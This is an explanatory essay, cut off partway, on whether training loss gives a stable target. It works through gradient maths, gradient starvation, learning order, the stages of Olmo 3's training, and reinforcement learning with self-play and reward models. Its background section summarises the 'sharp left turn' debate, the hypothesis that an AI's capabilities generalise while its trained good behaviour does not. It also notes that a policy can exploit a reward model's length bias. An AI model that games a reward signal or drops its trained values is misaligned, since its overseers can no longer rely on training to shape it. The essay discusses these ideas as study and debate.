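# Is training loss a stable optimisation target in machine learning?

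## The question and the ideas it needs

In machine learning, the training loss is a number that measures how badly a model performs on its training data. Training lowers the loss by changing the model in a very long series of small steps. Engineers choose the rule for calculating the loss before training starts, and in the simplest case they never change it, even when training lasts for months. Evolution by natural selection can be described in a similar way, because over many generations it tends to raise fitness, a measure of how well organisms reproduce.

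Training seems to differ from evolution in having a constant target. The engineer's rule stays the same from the first day of training to the last, whereas nothing in nature fixes the target for an animal population. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) gives the example of fur, which helps animals in a cold region but becomes a liability when the climate warms. Rivals, predators and parasites evolve in the meantime too. Sotala points out that an engineer who trains a model to classify pictures does not keep changing the criterion at random.

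That is a natural conclusion, but it depends on the words "constant" and "target", which people use in several senses. It also relies on assumptions about how training and natural selection work.

### Models and losses

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written together as θ. A large language model has billions of them. The value of θ determines which output the model gives for each input, so changing θ can change the output. A classifier of pet photographs, for instance, takes the pixels of a picture as input and outputs "dog" or "cat".

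Next-token prediction is a better running example because developers first train large language models on it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to one. The correct answer is the token that came next in the text.

A loss function is the rule that turns the model's output on one example into a number, lower being better. For next-token prediction the standard rule is

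loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct token and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.303 nats. A model that gave it 0.9 incurs 0.105. Complete confidence in the right token costs nothing, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would pay about 10.8 nats every time.

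The logarithm is convenient because it turns products into sums. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so adding up the losses on the individual tokens gives −ln of the probability that the model assigns to the passage. Lowering the total loss is therefore the same as making the training text more probable under the model.

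One example tells an engineer little, so training works with an average. The training objective is the average loss over a stated distribution of data, seen as a function of the parameters:

L(θ) = average of −ln p over the data, with p computed by the model with parameters θ

If the data consisted of two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 0.1 and the second a probability of 0.9, L(θ) would be 1.204 nats. In practice the distribution is something like "text of the kind found on the internet", which nobody can average over in full, so engineers measure the objective on the data they train on (the training loss) and on data they have held back (the validation loss). A model that has memorised its training examples can have a low training loss and a much higher validation loss.

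### The gradient-descent update

To lower L(θ), the training procedure needs to know which way to move each parameter. The gradient, written ∇L(θ), supplies this. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly and all the others stay put. The gradient points uphill, so training steps the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

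The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The symbol η (eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step length. If η is too large, the parameters overshoot and the loss can go up. If it is too small, training is very slow. Engineers often reduce η during training, as Arthur (2026) mentions in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*.

A toy model with a single parameter, θ, and a vocabulary of two tokens shows the arithmetic. The model gives the correct token a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = −2.197, this probability is 0.1 and the loss is 2.303 nats. The slope of the loss is −0.9, so the loss falls as θ rises. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update adds 0.45 to θ and brings it to −1.747. The probability of the correct token is now 0.148 and the loss is 1.908 nats. A real training run does the same for billions of parameters at once and repeats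 the step many times, usually with refinements such as a step size that adapts to each parameter.

Computing the exact gradient would mean going through the entire training set before every step. Engineers instead compute the gradient on a small random sample of examples, called a minibatch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, where "stochastic" means random. The minibatch gradient varies from step to step even if θ stays fixed, because the examples differ. If every example is equally likely to be drawn, the expected minibatch gradient equals the gradient of the full training loss.

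An objective is stationary if it assigns the same value to the same parameters at every point in training. Selection pressure is the size and direction of the change that a process, such as training or evolution, makes to a given trait at a given moment. The trait could be a model's skill at arithmetic or the thickness of an animal's coat. Stationarity is a property of the function L alone, while selection pressure also depends on the learner's current state.

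### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

In supervised training, each example pairs an input with the output the engineers want, and the loss measures the gap between that output and the model's. The labelled photographs are one case. Next-token prediction is another, but no one has to write the labels because the text already contains each next token. The examples exist before the model does, and the model's mistakes do not change them.

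Reinforcement learning works without a list of correct outputs. The model acts, and some procedure scores the result with a number called the reward. In this setting the model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions. A policy for the board game Go assigns probabilities to moves and receives a reward for winning. A language model can also act as a policy by writing out a solution to a mathematics problem, with a program that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training changes the parameters to raise the expected reward, which is equivalent to lowering a loss defined as the negative of the expected reward.

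The important difference is that a policy generates its own experience, so changing its parameters changes the data it trains on next. A Go program that learns a new opening then trains on the positions that opening leads to. If its opponent is also learning, a move that used to win can start to lose.

Developers of language models use both methods on the same system. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes how developers usually choose the text for the first stage, pre-training, and design the reward procedures and practice environments for the later stages. An answer about "training" can be right for one stage and wrong for another. A commenter on Sotala's essay made this point early on. The commenter granted that the objective in supervised learning is "typically stationary" but found evolution quite similar to reinforcement learning,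 especially the kind in which several learners compete.

### Natural selection

Arthur quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's classic three-part recipe for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies and behaviour (variation). These differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in their environment (selection). Offspring resemble their parents in these traits (heredity), so a successful variant becomes more common in the next generation. Fitness is the expected reproductive success of an organism or gene variant in a given environment, although biologists dispute the exact definition. Sotala gives the example of peppered moths in a city blackened by soot. If 1% of a light moth's 300 offspring survive to breed, its fitness is 3. If a gene for dark colouring hides its carriers from birds and raises survival by a third of a percentage point, their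 fitness is 4. This difference compounds, so if the two types start out equally common, the dark moths make up about 88% of the population after seven generations.

Loss goes down as things improve, whereas fitness goes up. Arthur remarks that a biologist may prefer to define fitness as F = −L and maximise it, and the mathematics stays the same. Whether loss and fitness resemble each other in any deeper way is disputed.

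### Where the dispute arose

The comparison owes much of its prominence to an argument about the dangers of AI. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism. He argued there that training a system hard on an exact loss function does not give it an internal goal of minimising that function that it would keep pursuing in new surroundings. His evidence, as he saw it, was that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, yet humans do not set out to maximise it. Inclusive genetic fitness counts an organism's own reproduction together with the help it gives to others who carry the same genes.

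The same comparison is central to Nate Soares's account of the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*. The term is his name for a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities start to carry over to many new domains but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Soares observed that when their descendants became clever enough to reason about genetic fitness, they invented condoms rather than adopting fitness as a goal.

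Several objections appeared in 2023. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that human abilities took off because culture let each generation keep part of what the previous one had learned, whereas earlier animals had lost nearly all of it at death. In his view, AI training has no equivalent bottleneck, so the human case is not evidence about it. The essay's first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy prompted a rebuttal, *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*.

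In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, the forum user CuriousApe11 (2023) asked why people compare the two processes. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture and learning rules, while gradient descent is a learning rule that engineers choose. In an essay, Sotala disputed the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness, arguing that evolution selects for particular traits and that fitness only measures how strongly it does so.

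Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the analogy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and new replies followed. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes dog breeding as a closer parallel, since breeders, like developers, decide what to select for. *The evolution argument sucks* objects that researchers can now study trained models directly, and that even poor evidence of that kind is worth more than an analogy with evolution.

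Much of this exchange is about how AI systems will behave in situations unlike their training. Three narrower questions underlie it, and readers can consider them without first settling how dangerous AI is.

1. Does a fixed loss press constantly on the learner? The loss function may stay the same for months while the parameters, and with them the gradient, change at every step. What matters is whether training pushes a given ability in the same direction and with the same force throughout.

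2. Is fitness a comparable criterion? One description has evolution applying a single standard, reproductive success, to fur in the cold and to bare skin in the heat. Another has it applying a different standard each time the climate turns. Both fit the same animals, so it takes some care to say what would make one description better than the other.

3. What does a loss value reveal about what a model has learned? The two-token example above had an average loss of 1.204 nats, from probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.3 both times would have exactly the same average.

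## A fixed loss does not press constantly

Whether a model has a stable target depends on whether "stable" refers to the loss formula, the training objective, or the selection pressure on the model. Even if an engineer never changes the formula, the objective can change, and the pressure can vary while the objective stays fixed.

### Formula, objective and pressure

Because the objective L(θ) is an average over data, an engineer can change it by changing the data, without touching the formula −ln p. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 on hard examples and 0.9 on easy ones, its loss is 1.204 nats on data with equal numbers of both. With the same parameters, its loss is 0.325 nats on data where nine out of ten examples are easy.

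Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, deliberately changed an objective in this way. They trained a model with 290 million parameters and estimated when it learned each token in a sample of a billion. They then resumed training from step 2,000 on a new mixture that gave more weight to texts with many tokens the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. This made L a different function, although the formula was still −ln p. Validation loss fell 11% faster than on the original mixture. Training loss also fell faster, but towards a higher floor.

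If the data distribution also stays fixed, the objective is stationary, but the pressure still changes. In the one-parameter toy model, a single update to θ changed the slope of the loss L from −0.9 to −0.852 without changing L itself. The slope varies with θ because the loss is curved. It is steep where the model is badly wrong and almost flat where it is confidently right.

### The push on a single prediction

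The same pattern holds for a vocabulary of any size, and the calculation is short. A language model does not compute probabilities directly. For each token k it first computes a score called a logit, written z_k. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

If the correct token is c, the loss is

−ln p_c = −z_c + ln Σ_j e^(z_j)

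Differentiate both terms with respect to z_k. The first contributes −1 if k is the correct token and 0 otherwise. The second contributes e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), which is p_k again. Let y_k be 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. Then

∂(loss)/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

Training steps against the gradient, so the correct token's logit gets an upward push of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The push is 0.9 when p is 0.1, and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Each wrong token's logit gets a downward push equal to that token's probability. If the text has "Paris" and the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.6, "Lyon" gets most of the downward push.

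He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, describe how next-token loss acts on the last layer of a language model, which has a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model takes the dot product of that token's row and the hidden state, an internal summary of the text so far. The loss pulls the correct token's row towards the hidden state and pushes all the other rows away from it. The strength of each pull or push depends on p − y, the difference between the token's predicted probability and its target value.

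For parameters deeper in the network, the chain rule multiplies the error on each logit by the sensitivity of that logit to the parameter:

∇L(θ) = average of Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇z_k

A parameter can receive a small gradient because the model's error is small or because the parameter has little effect on the logits that are wrong. Both factors change as the model learns.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) extended this reasoning to the effect of one training step on the model's prediction for another input. In their formula, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates, the change in log-probability is approximately −η times the product of three terms: the error p − y on the training example, a measure of how much the model's outputs for the two inputs depend on the same parameters, and a term that converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of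 Deep Learning* (2025) uses this decomposition for a "force analysis" of neural networks.

If the error is zero, the update does not change the prediction for the other input. But a smaller error does not always make the predictions change less. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) tracked these terms while fine-tuning a model that handles both pictures and text. The error term decayed steadily, but the log-probabilities kept changing by roughly the same amount at each step.

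### Gradient starvation

The error p − y is computed from the whole prediction, so all the input's features share it. When several features point to the same answer and one of them has already made the model confident, the gradient for the others shrinks too.

A classifier with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose that the inputs are 1 and 0.5 and that both agree with the label. The margin is m = w₁ + 0.5w₂, the model gives the correct label a probability of σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Differentiating gives the pull on the second weight:

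pull on w₂ = 0.5σ(−m)

The pull is 0.25 at m = 0 and about 0.009 at m = 4. It depends only on the total margin, regardless of which feature produced that margin. With w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0, the model ignores the second feature completely, yet the pull on w₂ is only about 0.009.

If both weights start at zero and training proceeds in tiny steps, w₁ grows twice as fast as w₂. When the margin reaches 4, w₁ is 3.2 and w₂ is 1.6. If the first feature had been missing, w₂ would have reached about 4.6 after the same amount of training. On a new input that has only the second feature, the model trained on both features gives the correct label a probability of 69%, compared with 91% for the model trained on the second feature alone.

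The pull never reaches exactly zero in this example, so more training still helps in principle, but very slowly. Going from a margin of 4 to 8 takes about fifty times as long as going from 0 to 4.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gave the effect its name, "gradient starvation". In that paper's setting, one feature is present in every example and another in only some of them, and the common feature slows the learning of the rare one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a more general result. For them a feature is a pattern across the dataset that the network can respond to at the start of training. Each feature has a strength s, and the fully trained network has a response z* to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

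dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

The theorem shows that strengthening the first feature makes the trained network respond less to the second, provided the first is already the stronger of the two and the examples mix them slightly. This effect remains at the end of training, so it is more than slow learning. The theorem rests on restrictive assumptions: there are two classes and two features, the network behaves like a linear function of its parameters, and a penalty on large weights keeps the optimum finite.

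Pezeshki and colleagues tested ordinary networks to see whether the effect occurs outside those assumptions. In one experiment, the network had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely divide the groups, the network used the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Training for longer did not change this, and neither did a different optimiser or any of several standard remedies for overfitting.

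Another experiment trained a network to sort about 162,000 photographs of celebrities into blond and dark-haired. Only 0.85% of the pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on the group it handled worst. The researchers then replaced the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which prevents one feature from building up a huge margin, so the others keep some influence on training. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell by three percentage points. The pictures evidently contained enough information to do much better on the rare group, but ordinary training had not extracted it. The remedy did require the researchers to tune four extra settings for this task.

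Their experiment with coloured handwritten digits is less convincing as a case of starvation. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, and the digit's colour matched the label 80 to 90% of the time in training. The test set reversed this relation, and accuracy fell from 91.1% to 23.7%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour therefore predicted the training labels better than shape did, and any method that lowered the training loss would have relied on it.

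Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero training loss by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Following the arrows is easier, and once the network does so, hardly any error remains to make it learn chess. In their view, the problem is that the network never learns the game, not the arrows themselves. They add that starvation can also be useful because it can keep a network from learning weak patterns that would not hold on new data.

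Two papers from 2026 apply the term to language models, and both use it loosely. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) approximates the loss near a minimum as a quadratic bowl. It argues that the steep directions correspond to syntax and the shallow ones to meaning, so syntax dominates the gradient. This could well explain why models learn meaning slowly. In a quadratic bowl, however, the gradient along each of these directions is independent of the others, so the gradient for meaning is weak from the start and progress on syntax does not reduce it.

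*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) claims that common, easy tokens use up the training budget before a model can learn rare and important ones. The claim is weaker for tokens that the model already predicts well, because p − y is close to zero for them and each contributes almost nothing to the gradient. It is more plausible early in training, or when there are so many easy tokens that their small contributions add up.

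### Text that no model can predict

So far, weak pressure has gone together with low loss, but on unpredictable text the pressure can be weak even when the loss is not low. Suppose a character in a story tosses a fair coin and the next token is "heads" or "tails". The best a model can do is be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true frequencies. It then gives each token a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 0.693 nats whichever way the coin lands.

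Suppose a model predicting a fair coin gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each. When the coin comes up heads, training pushes the logit for "heads" up by 0.5 and the logit for "tails" down by 0.5. When it comes up tails, the pushes are reversed, so they average to zero. More generally, if a token's true frequency in some context is q and the model's probability for it is p, the average push on its logit is q − p. If the model gave "heads" a probability of 0.6, the average push on that logit would be −0.1, and it would shrink to zero as the probability approached 0.5.

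The individual pushes do not shrink. In a minibatch with 100 coin tosses, the average push on "heads" typically differs from zero by about 0.05, in a random direction, so the parameters keep jittering even though the pressure on this prediction has ended.

Unlike the coin toss, a half-learned fact exerts lasting pressure, because every example pushes in the same direction. If the model gives "Ouagadougou" a probability of 0.5 as the capital of Burkina Faso, the loss is again 0.693 nats and the gradient on each example again has size 0.5, but the push is always upwards.

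Both kinds of token contribute to the average loss of a real model. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for several models in Pythia, a public family of language models. Losses close to zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the average. Most of it came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, which means the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. These losses alone do not distinguish coin tosses from facts that the model lacks.

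Gradients can also cancel when both examples are learnable. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) attributes a marked slowdown in the fall of the loss to "zero-sum learning", in which the gradients of different examples point in opposite directions, so a step that improves the model on one makes it worse on another. Each example still has its own gradient, but the gradients largely cancel when averaged. The paper links the advantage of larger models to a milder slowdown, which suggests that these conflicts depend partly on the model's limits and are not a fixed property of the text.

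### The order in which abilities appear

The average pressure on an ability depends on how often the training data require it and how badly the model still does there, so it should peak at different times for different abilities. Michaud and colleagues' theory of training is based on a version of this idea. They conjecture that knowledge comes in discrete units, "quanta", which a model has either learned or not, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. They also assume that frequency of use follows a power law, with the k-th most common unit used at a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

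If the number of steps needed to learn a unit is inversely proportional to its frequency, the k-th unit takes k^(α+1) times as long to learn as the first. With α = 0.4, the tenth takes 25 times as long and the hundredth about 630 times. The model learns each unit suddenly, but there are so many units that the average loss declines smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues showed this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of very different frequencies. In each subtask, the network received 100 random bits and had to output whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different times, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

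During the plateau before the drop, the network makes large errors but hardly improves, because any one or two of the three bits carry no information about the answer. Until the network has begun to combine all three, the correct answers are effectively random given the features it has, and the gradients from different examples nearly cancel. The loss therefore exerts little pressure both before the network learns a subtask, when its errors have no usable pattern, and afterwards, when few errors are left.

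In real language, however, the Pythia models improved gradually on most tokens over several model sizes, and Michaud and colleagues themselves call the discreteness of knowledge "probably our riskiest assumption". *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that their model usually predicts too slow an improvement over training steps. In its alternative, the Domino model, the n-th skill is learned at a time proportional to n when the optimiser adapts its step sizes. The hundredth skill would then take 100 times as long to arrive as the first, instead of 630 times. The skills are learned in the same order, but their timing depends on the optimiser as well as on the loss.

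Wang and colleagues looked for such steps in realistic training. They ran more than 110 pre-training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text, and followed the loss on individual tokens in the validation data. The typical curve was flat, dropped within a limited stretch of training, and was flat again. They fitted each one with an S-shaped function:

loss at step a ≈ final loss + Δ[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

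Here Δ is the size of the drop, λ its sharpness and τ the training step at its midpoint. The drops had much the same shape whenever they occurred, and the spread of their midpoints mostly determined how fast the overall loss fell. Loss dropped early on tokens from books, papers and general web pages, later on mathematics, and later still on explicit reasoning and code. It dropped on common tokens before rare ones, and on tokens that a model can predict from a short context before those that need a long one.

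This evidence is limited because fitting a function with a single drop to a noisy curve will produce a single main drop, even if the true curve has several small ones. A flat loss also does not prove that the pressure is zero, since opposing pressures may cancel out.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to testing the pressure directly. They trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of varying length, sorted the training examples into 100 bins by when the model learned them, and then resumed training from different points with extra examples from one bin at a time. The most useful bins were 25 to 30 from step 100,000, 50 to 60 from step 200,000, and 70 to 90 from step 300,000. Bins far from the current stage helped little and sometimes did harm. The rules of arithmetic and the loss formula were the same in every run, but the examples the model could learn most from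 changed as training progressed.

Language models also acquire abilities in a fairly similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested models from four families on 91 simple tasks, using versions saved at intervals during pre-training. For each task, they recorded when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold. Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation between the orderings was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals, came no earlier than its parts.

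The agreement depends on how the arrival of a skill is defined. When Liu and colleagues defined it relative to each model's own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They suspect that a weak model can get close to its own low best score early without being good at the task.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random ordering of the training data with three orderings based on linguistic properties, in models of 14 to 410 million parameters, and found that training went through a common sequence of phases under all four. This suggests that the order in which models learn does not simply reflect the order in which they see the data.

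The exact step at which a model gains an ability is less certain, especially early in training. He et al. point out that researchers usually date an ability by the model's output, which passes through a last layer that is still learning. After 1,000 steps, one Pythia model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When He et al. fed the same hidden state into the last layer of the finished model, "are" became more likely than "is". The hidden state therefore already contained some information that the model's own last layer did not yet express. In small test runs, raising the learning rate of that layer alone closed such gaps sooner and had little effect on the final loss.

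### Does the pressure persist as a correction?

A good reply is that the pressure persists even where the gradient is close to zero, much as a spring at rest exerts no force but still holds a door shut. A model that has learned to add gets almost no pull from sums it solves correctly, but the pull would return if it started to get them wrong. In the two-weight example, the pull on w₂ rises from 0.009 back to 0.25 if the margin falls from 4 to 0.

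Wang and colleagues resumed training the arithmetic model with wrong answers in 5% of the examples. When they corrupted examples of a kind the model had not learned by the end of the original run, the validation loss was almost the same as with clean data. When they corrupted examples of a kind it had learned very early, the model forgot things it had learned and the loss jumped, then continued to fall at about the same rate as before.

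An ability the model had acquired long ago was thus still sensitive to the data, even though those data no longer contributed much to its progress. That fits the idea of a restoring force, but the test was harsh, because when a model is nearly certain of the right answer, a wrong label produces a push of almost 1 on the wrong token, the largest possible. Removing some of the old examples was a much milder change. When Wang and colleagues shifted 10 percentage points of the training mixture from early-learned examples to ones the model was about to learn, the model reached a given loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner.

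So the reply is right about abilities that the training data keep exercising. But training can correct a decline only if some example reveals the error. If sums disappear from the data, the loss no longer penalises a decline in addition. The reply also does not apply to a feature that the model never learned because of gradient starvation, such as chess in the network with the chess book.

The loss also depends on the model's predictions and not on how the model arrives at them. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a rule from examples in the prompt without any change to the parameters, is a well-studied case. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) trained models on a task in which they could either read the right label off an example in the context or memorise it in their parameters. In-context learning appeared first, but with much longer training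 it faded and memorisation slowly replaced it, while the training loss kept falling. This happened even when reading the context was enough to solve every training example. An earlier study of the same setting had stopped training before the ability peaked, when it still looked permanent.

Training did not correct the model's shift from the general solution to memorising because the shift did not increase the training loss. A user who cared about new labels, which the model could not have memorised, would have seen its performance get much worse. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that it is unsurprising for the model to end up memorising if memorising achieves a lower loss. It is harder to explain why the general solution appears at all and then fades.

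Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the change inside the network. They found that the network ends up with a hybrid strategy, which uses the context but also relies on memorised labels. This hybrid shares some of its machinery with in-context learning, and in their setting in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the hybrid. The hybrid therefore helps in-context learning develop and later displaces it. Singh and colleagues used this account to find a version of the task in which in-context learning persists, so its disappearance is not inevitable.

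## When the training objective itself changes

Most of the experiments so far kept the data and the loss formula fixed, or changed the data once. Developers of large language models change the data or the loss formula several times while building a single model, so "the training loss" refers to several different functions of the same parameters over the course of training.

### The stages of one model

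Few developers publish everything they did to train a model, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did in *Olmo 3*, releasing the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained in six stages.

| Stage | Data | Loss | Change from the stage before |
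|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of general text | Next-token loss | – |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering | Next-token loss | Data |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | Next-token loss | Data |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.25 million prompts with responses | Next-token loss | Data |
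| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse response | Preference loss | Both |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts, with responses by the model itself | Negative expected reward | Both |

The first four stages use the formula −ln p, but each averages it over different data, so each has its own objective. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six newer open models, says midtraining "continues the same objective" on more carefully chosen text. The formula does stay the same, but changing the text changes the average.

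Developers also decide which tokens count toward the loss. In the supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the loss covers only the assistant's tokens and ignores the user's, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared two midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens on transcripts in which a model uses software tools, one that included the tools' output in the loss and one that did not. After identical fine-tuning, the model trained to predict tool output scored about 10 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The paper suggests that long, noisy logs used up capacity the model needed for its own actions, but it did not test this explanation.

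Preference tuning changes the formula as well. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Let m be the log-probability of the better response minus that of the worse one, and let m₀ be the value of m at the start of the stage. The loss is

loss = −ln σ(β(m − m₀))

where β is a positive constant and σ is the S-shaped function from the earlier examples. At the start m equals m₀, so the loss is 0.693 nats however good or bad the model is. It falls as the model comes to favour the better response more strongly than it did at first.

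Ettinger and colleagues found that training with this formula could improve a model using text that did not help under the next-token loss. They paired better responses from a large model with worse ones from a much smaller model. Their 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this stage. Further supervised fine-tuning on the better responses lowered the average to 64.5, and all ten scores fell. DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9. They conjecture that the better responses were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from, so imitating them did harm, but the contrast with a much worse response was still informative.

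The stages have no standard order. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers trained five copies by reinforcement learning, each for a different kind of work. They then merged the copies' parameters into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which returned the loss formula to −ln p.

### Expected reward as a fixed function

A policy generates its own training data, so it is natural to think that the objective in reinforcement learning must move. The mathematics of policy gradients shows that it need not. For a single prompt, let π_θ(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, and let r(y) be the reward for that response. The expected reward is

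J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y)

If the reward rule is fixed, only π_θ(y) depends on the parameters. The derivative of ln π is ∇π/π, so ∇π equals π∇ln π, and the gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y) ∇ln π_θ(y)

This is an average over the policy's own responses, which a program can estimate by sampling some. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples a response y and makes the update

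θ ← θ + η r(y) ∇ln π_θ(y)

The sign is positive because training raises the reward. When the reward is 1, the step is the same one supervised training would take if y were in its training text. Other rewards make the step larger or smaller, or reverse it.

The one-parameter toy model again shows how strong the push is. Let the policy answer correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then J is simply p. A correct answer turns up with probability p and moves θ by η(1 − p), while a wrong answer leaves θ where it was. Dividing out η, the average push is

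p(1 − p)

The push on the policy is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99. Supervised training on the correct answer would give a push of 0.99 at p = 0.01. The policy gets much less there because it is rewarded only when it produces a correct answer, which it rarely does.

Suppose training raises p from 0.2 to 0.8. A sample of 100 responses contained about 20 correct answers before training and contains about 80 after it, so the training data have changed a lot. But J is still the same function of θ. If we reload the old parameters and measure the expected reward again, we will get 0.2, apart from sampling noise. The same holds for a Go program that plays against a fixed opponent, since each setting of its parameters has a single expected result.

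This argument holds only if the set of prompts and the reward rule are fixed. In Olmo 3, the program that checks mathematical answers is a fixed rule. For open-ended conversation, another language model scores each response between 0 and 1. As long as nobody retrains or replaces that judge, its scoring is also a fixed rule, even if its scores are sometimes wrong.

### Changing opponents and retrained reward models

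In self-play, a policy trains against a copy of itself or an earlier version, so the opponent changes during training. For example, a rock-paper-scissors policy might play rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the policy's expected score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and training pushes it towards rock. If the opponent switches to paper, its expected score falls to −0.4, and training pushes it towards scissors.

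The expected score is now J(θ, φ), where φ stands for the opponent's parameters. J is a fixed function of both players' parameters, since the rules of the game never change. But each learner adjusts only its own parameters, and the function of θ that it climbs varies with φ.

A policy playing an exact copy of itself in a symmetric zero-sum game has an expected score of zero, however skilled it is, so the self-play score cannot measure progress. The gradient is usually not zero, because it measures how the score would change if only one of the two players changed. In rock-paper-scissors, following the gradient can make the players cycle through the same strategies. Developers can check whether a policy has improved by testing it against a fixed set of opponents, which gives them a stationary measure even though they do not train on it.

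A reward model creates a similar problem. Developers train this network on people's choices between pairs of responses so that it can score new responses without a person. As the policy learns, its responses may stop resembling those in the original comparisons, which makes the scores less reliable. Developers can then collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model.

Suppose the original reward model gives long answers a reward of 0.8 and short ones 0.6. A policy that writes long answers 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.78. If the retrained reward model gives long answers 0.4 and short ones still 0.6, the expected reward of the unchanged policy drops to 0.42, and the best policy is now to write only short answers. A bias toward length is realistic, as Ettinger and colleagues report that language models acting as judges tend to prefer longer responses. To counter this, they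 limited the length difference within many of their preference pairs to 100 tokens.

### Eight attempts at one problem

REINFORCE updates are noisy because they depend on individual sampled responses, and with rewards of 0 and 1, failed responses contribute nothing to them. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for responses that did better than the baseline and negative for those that did worse. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one and so the baseline terms average to zero.

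Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gets its baseline from several attempts at the same prompt. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

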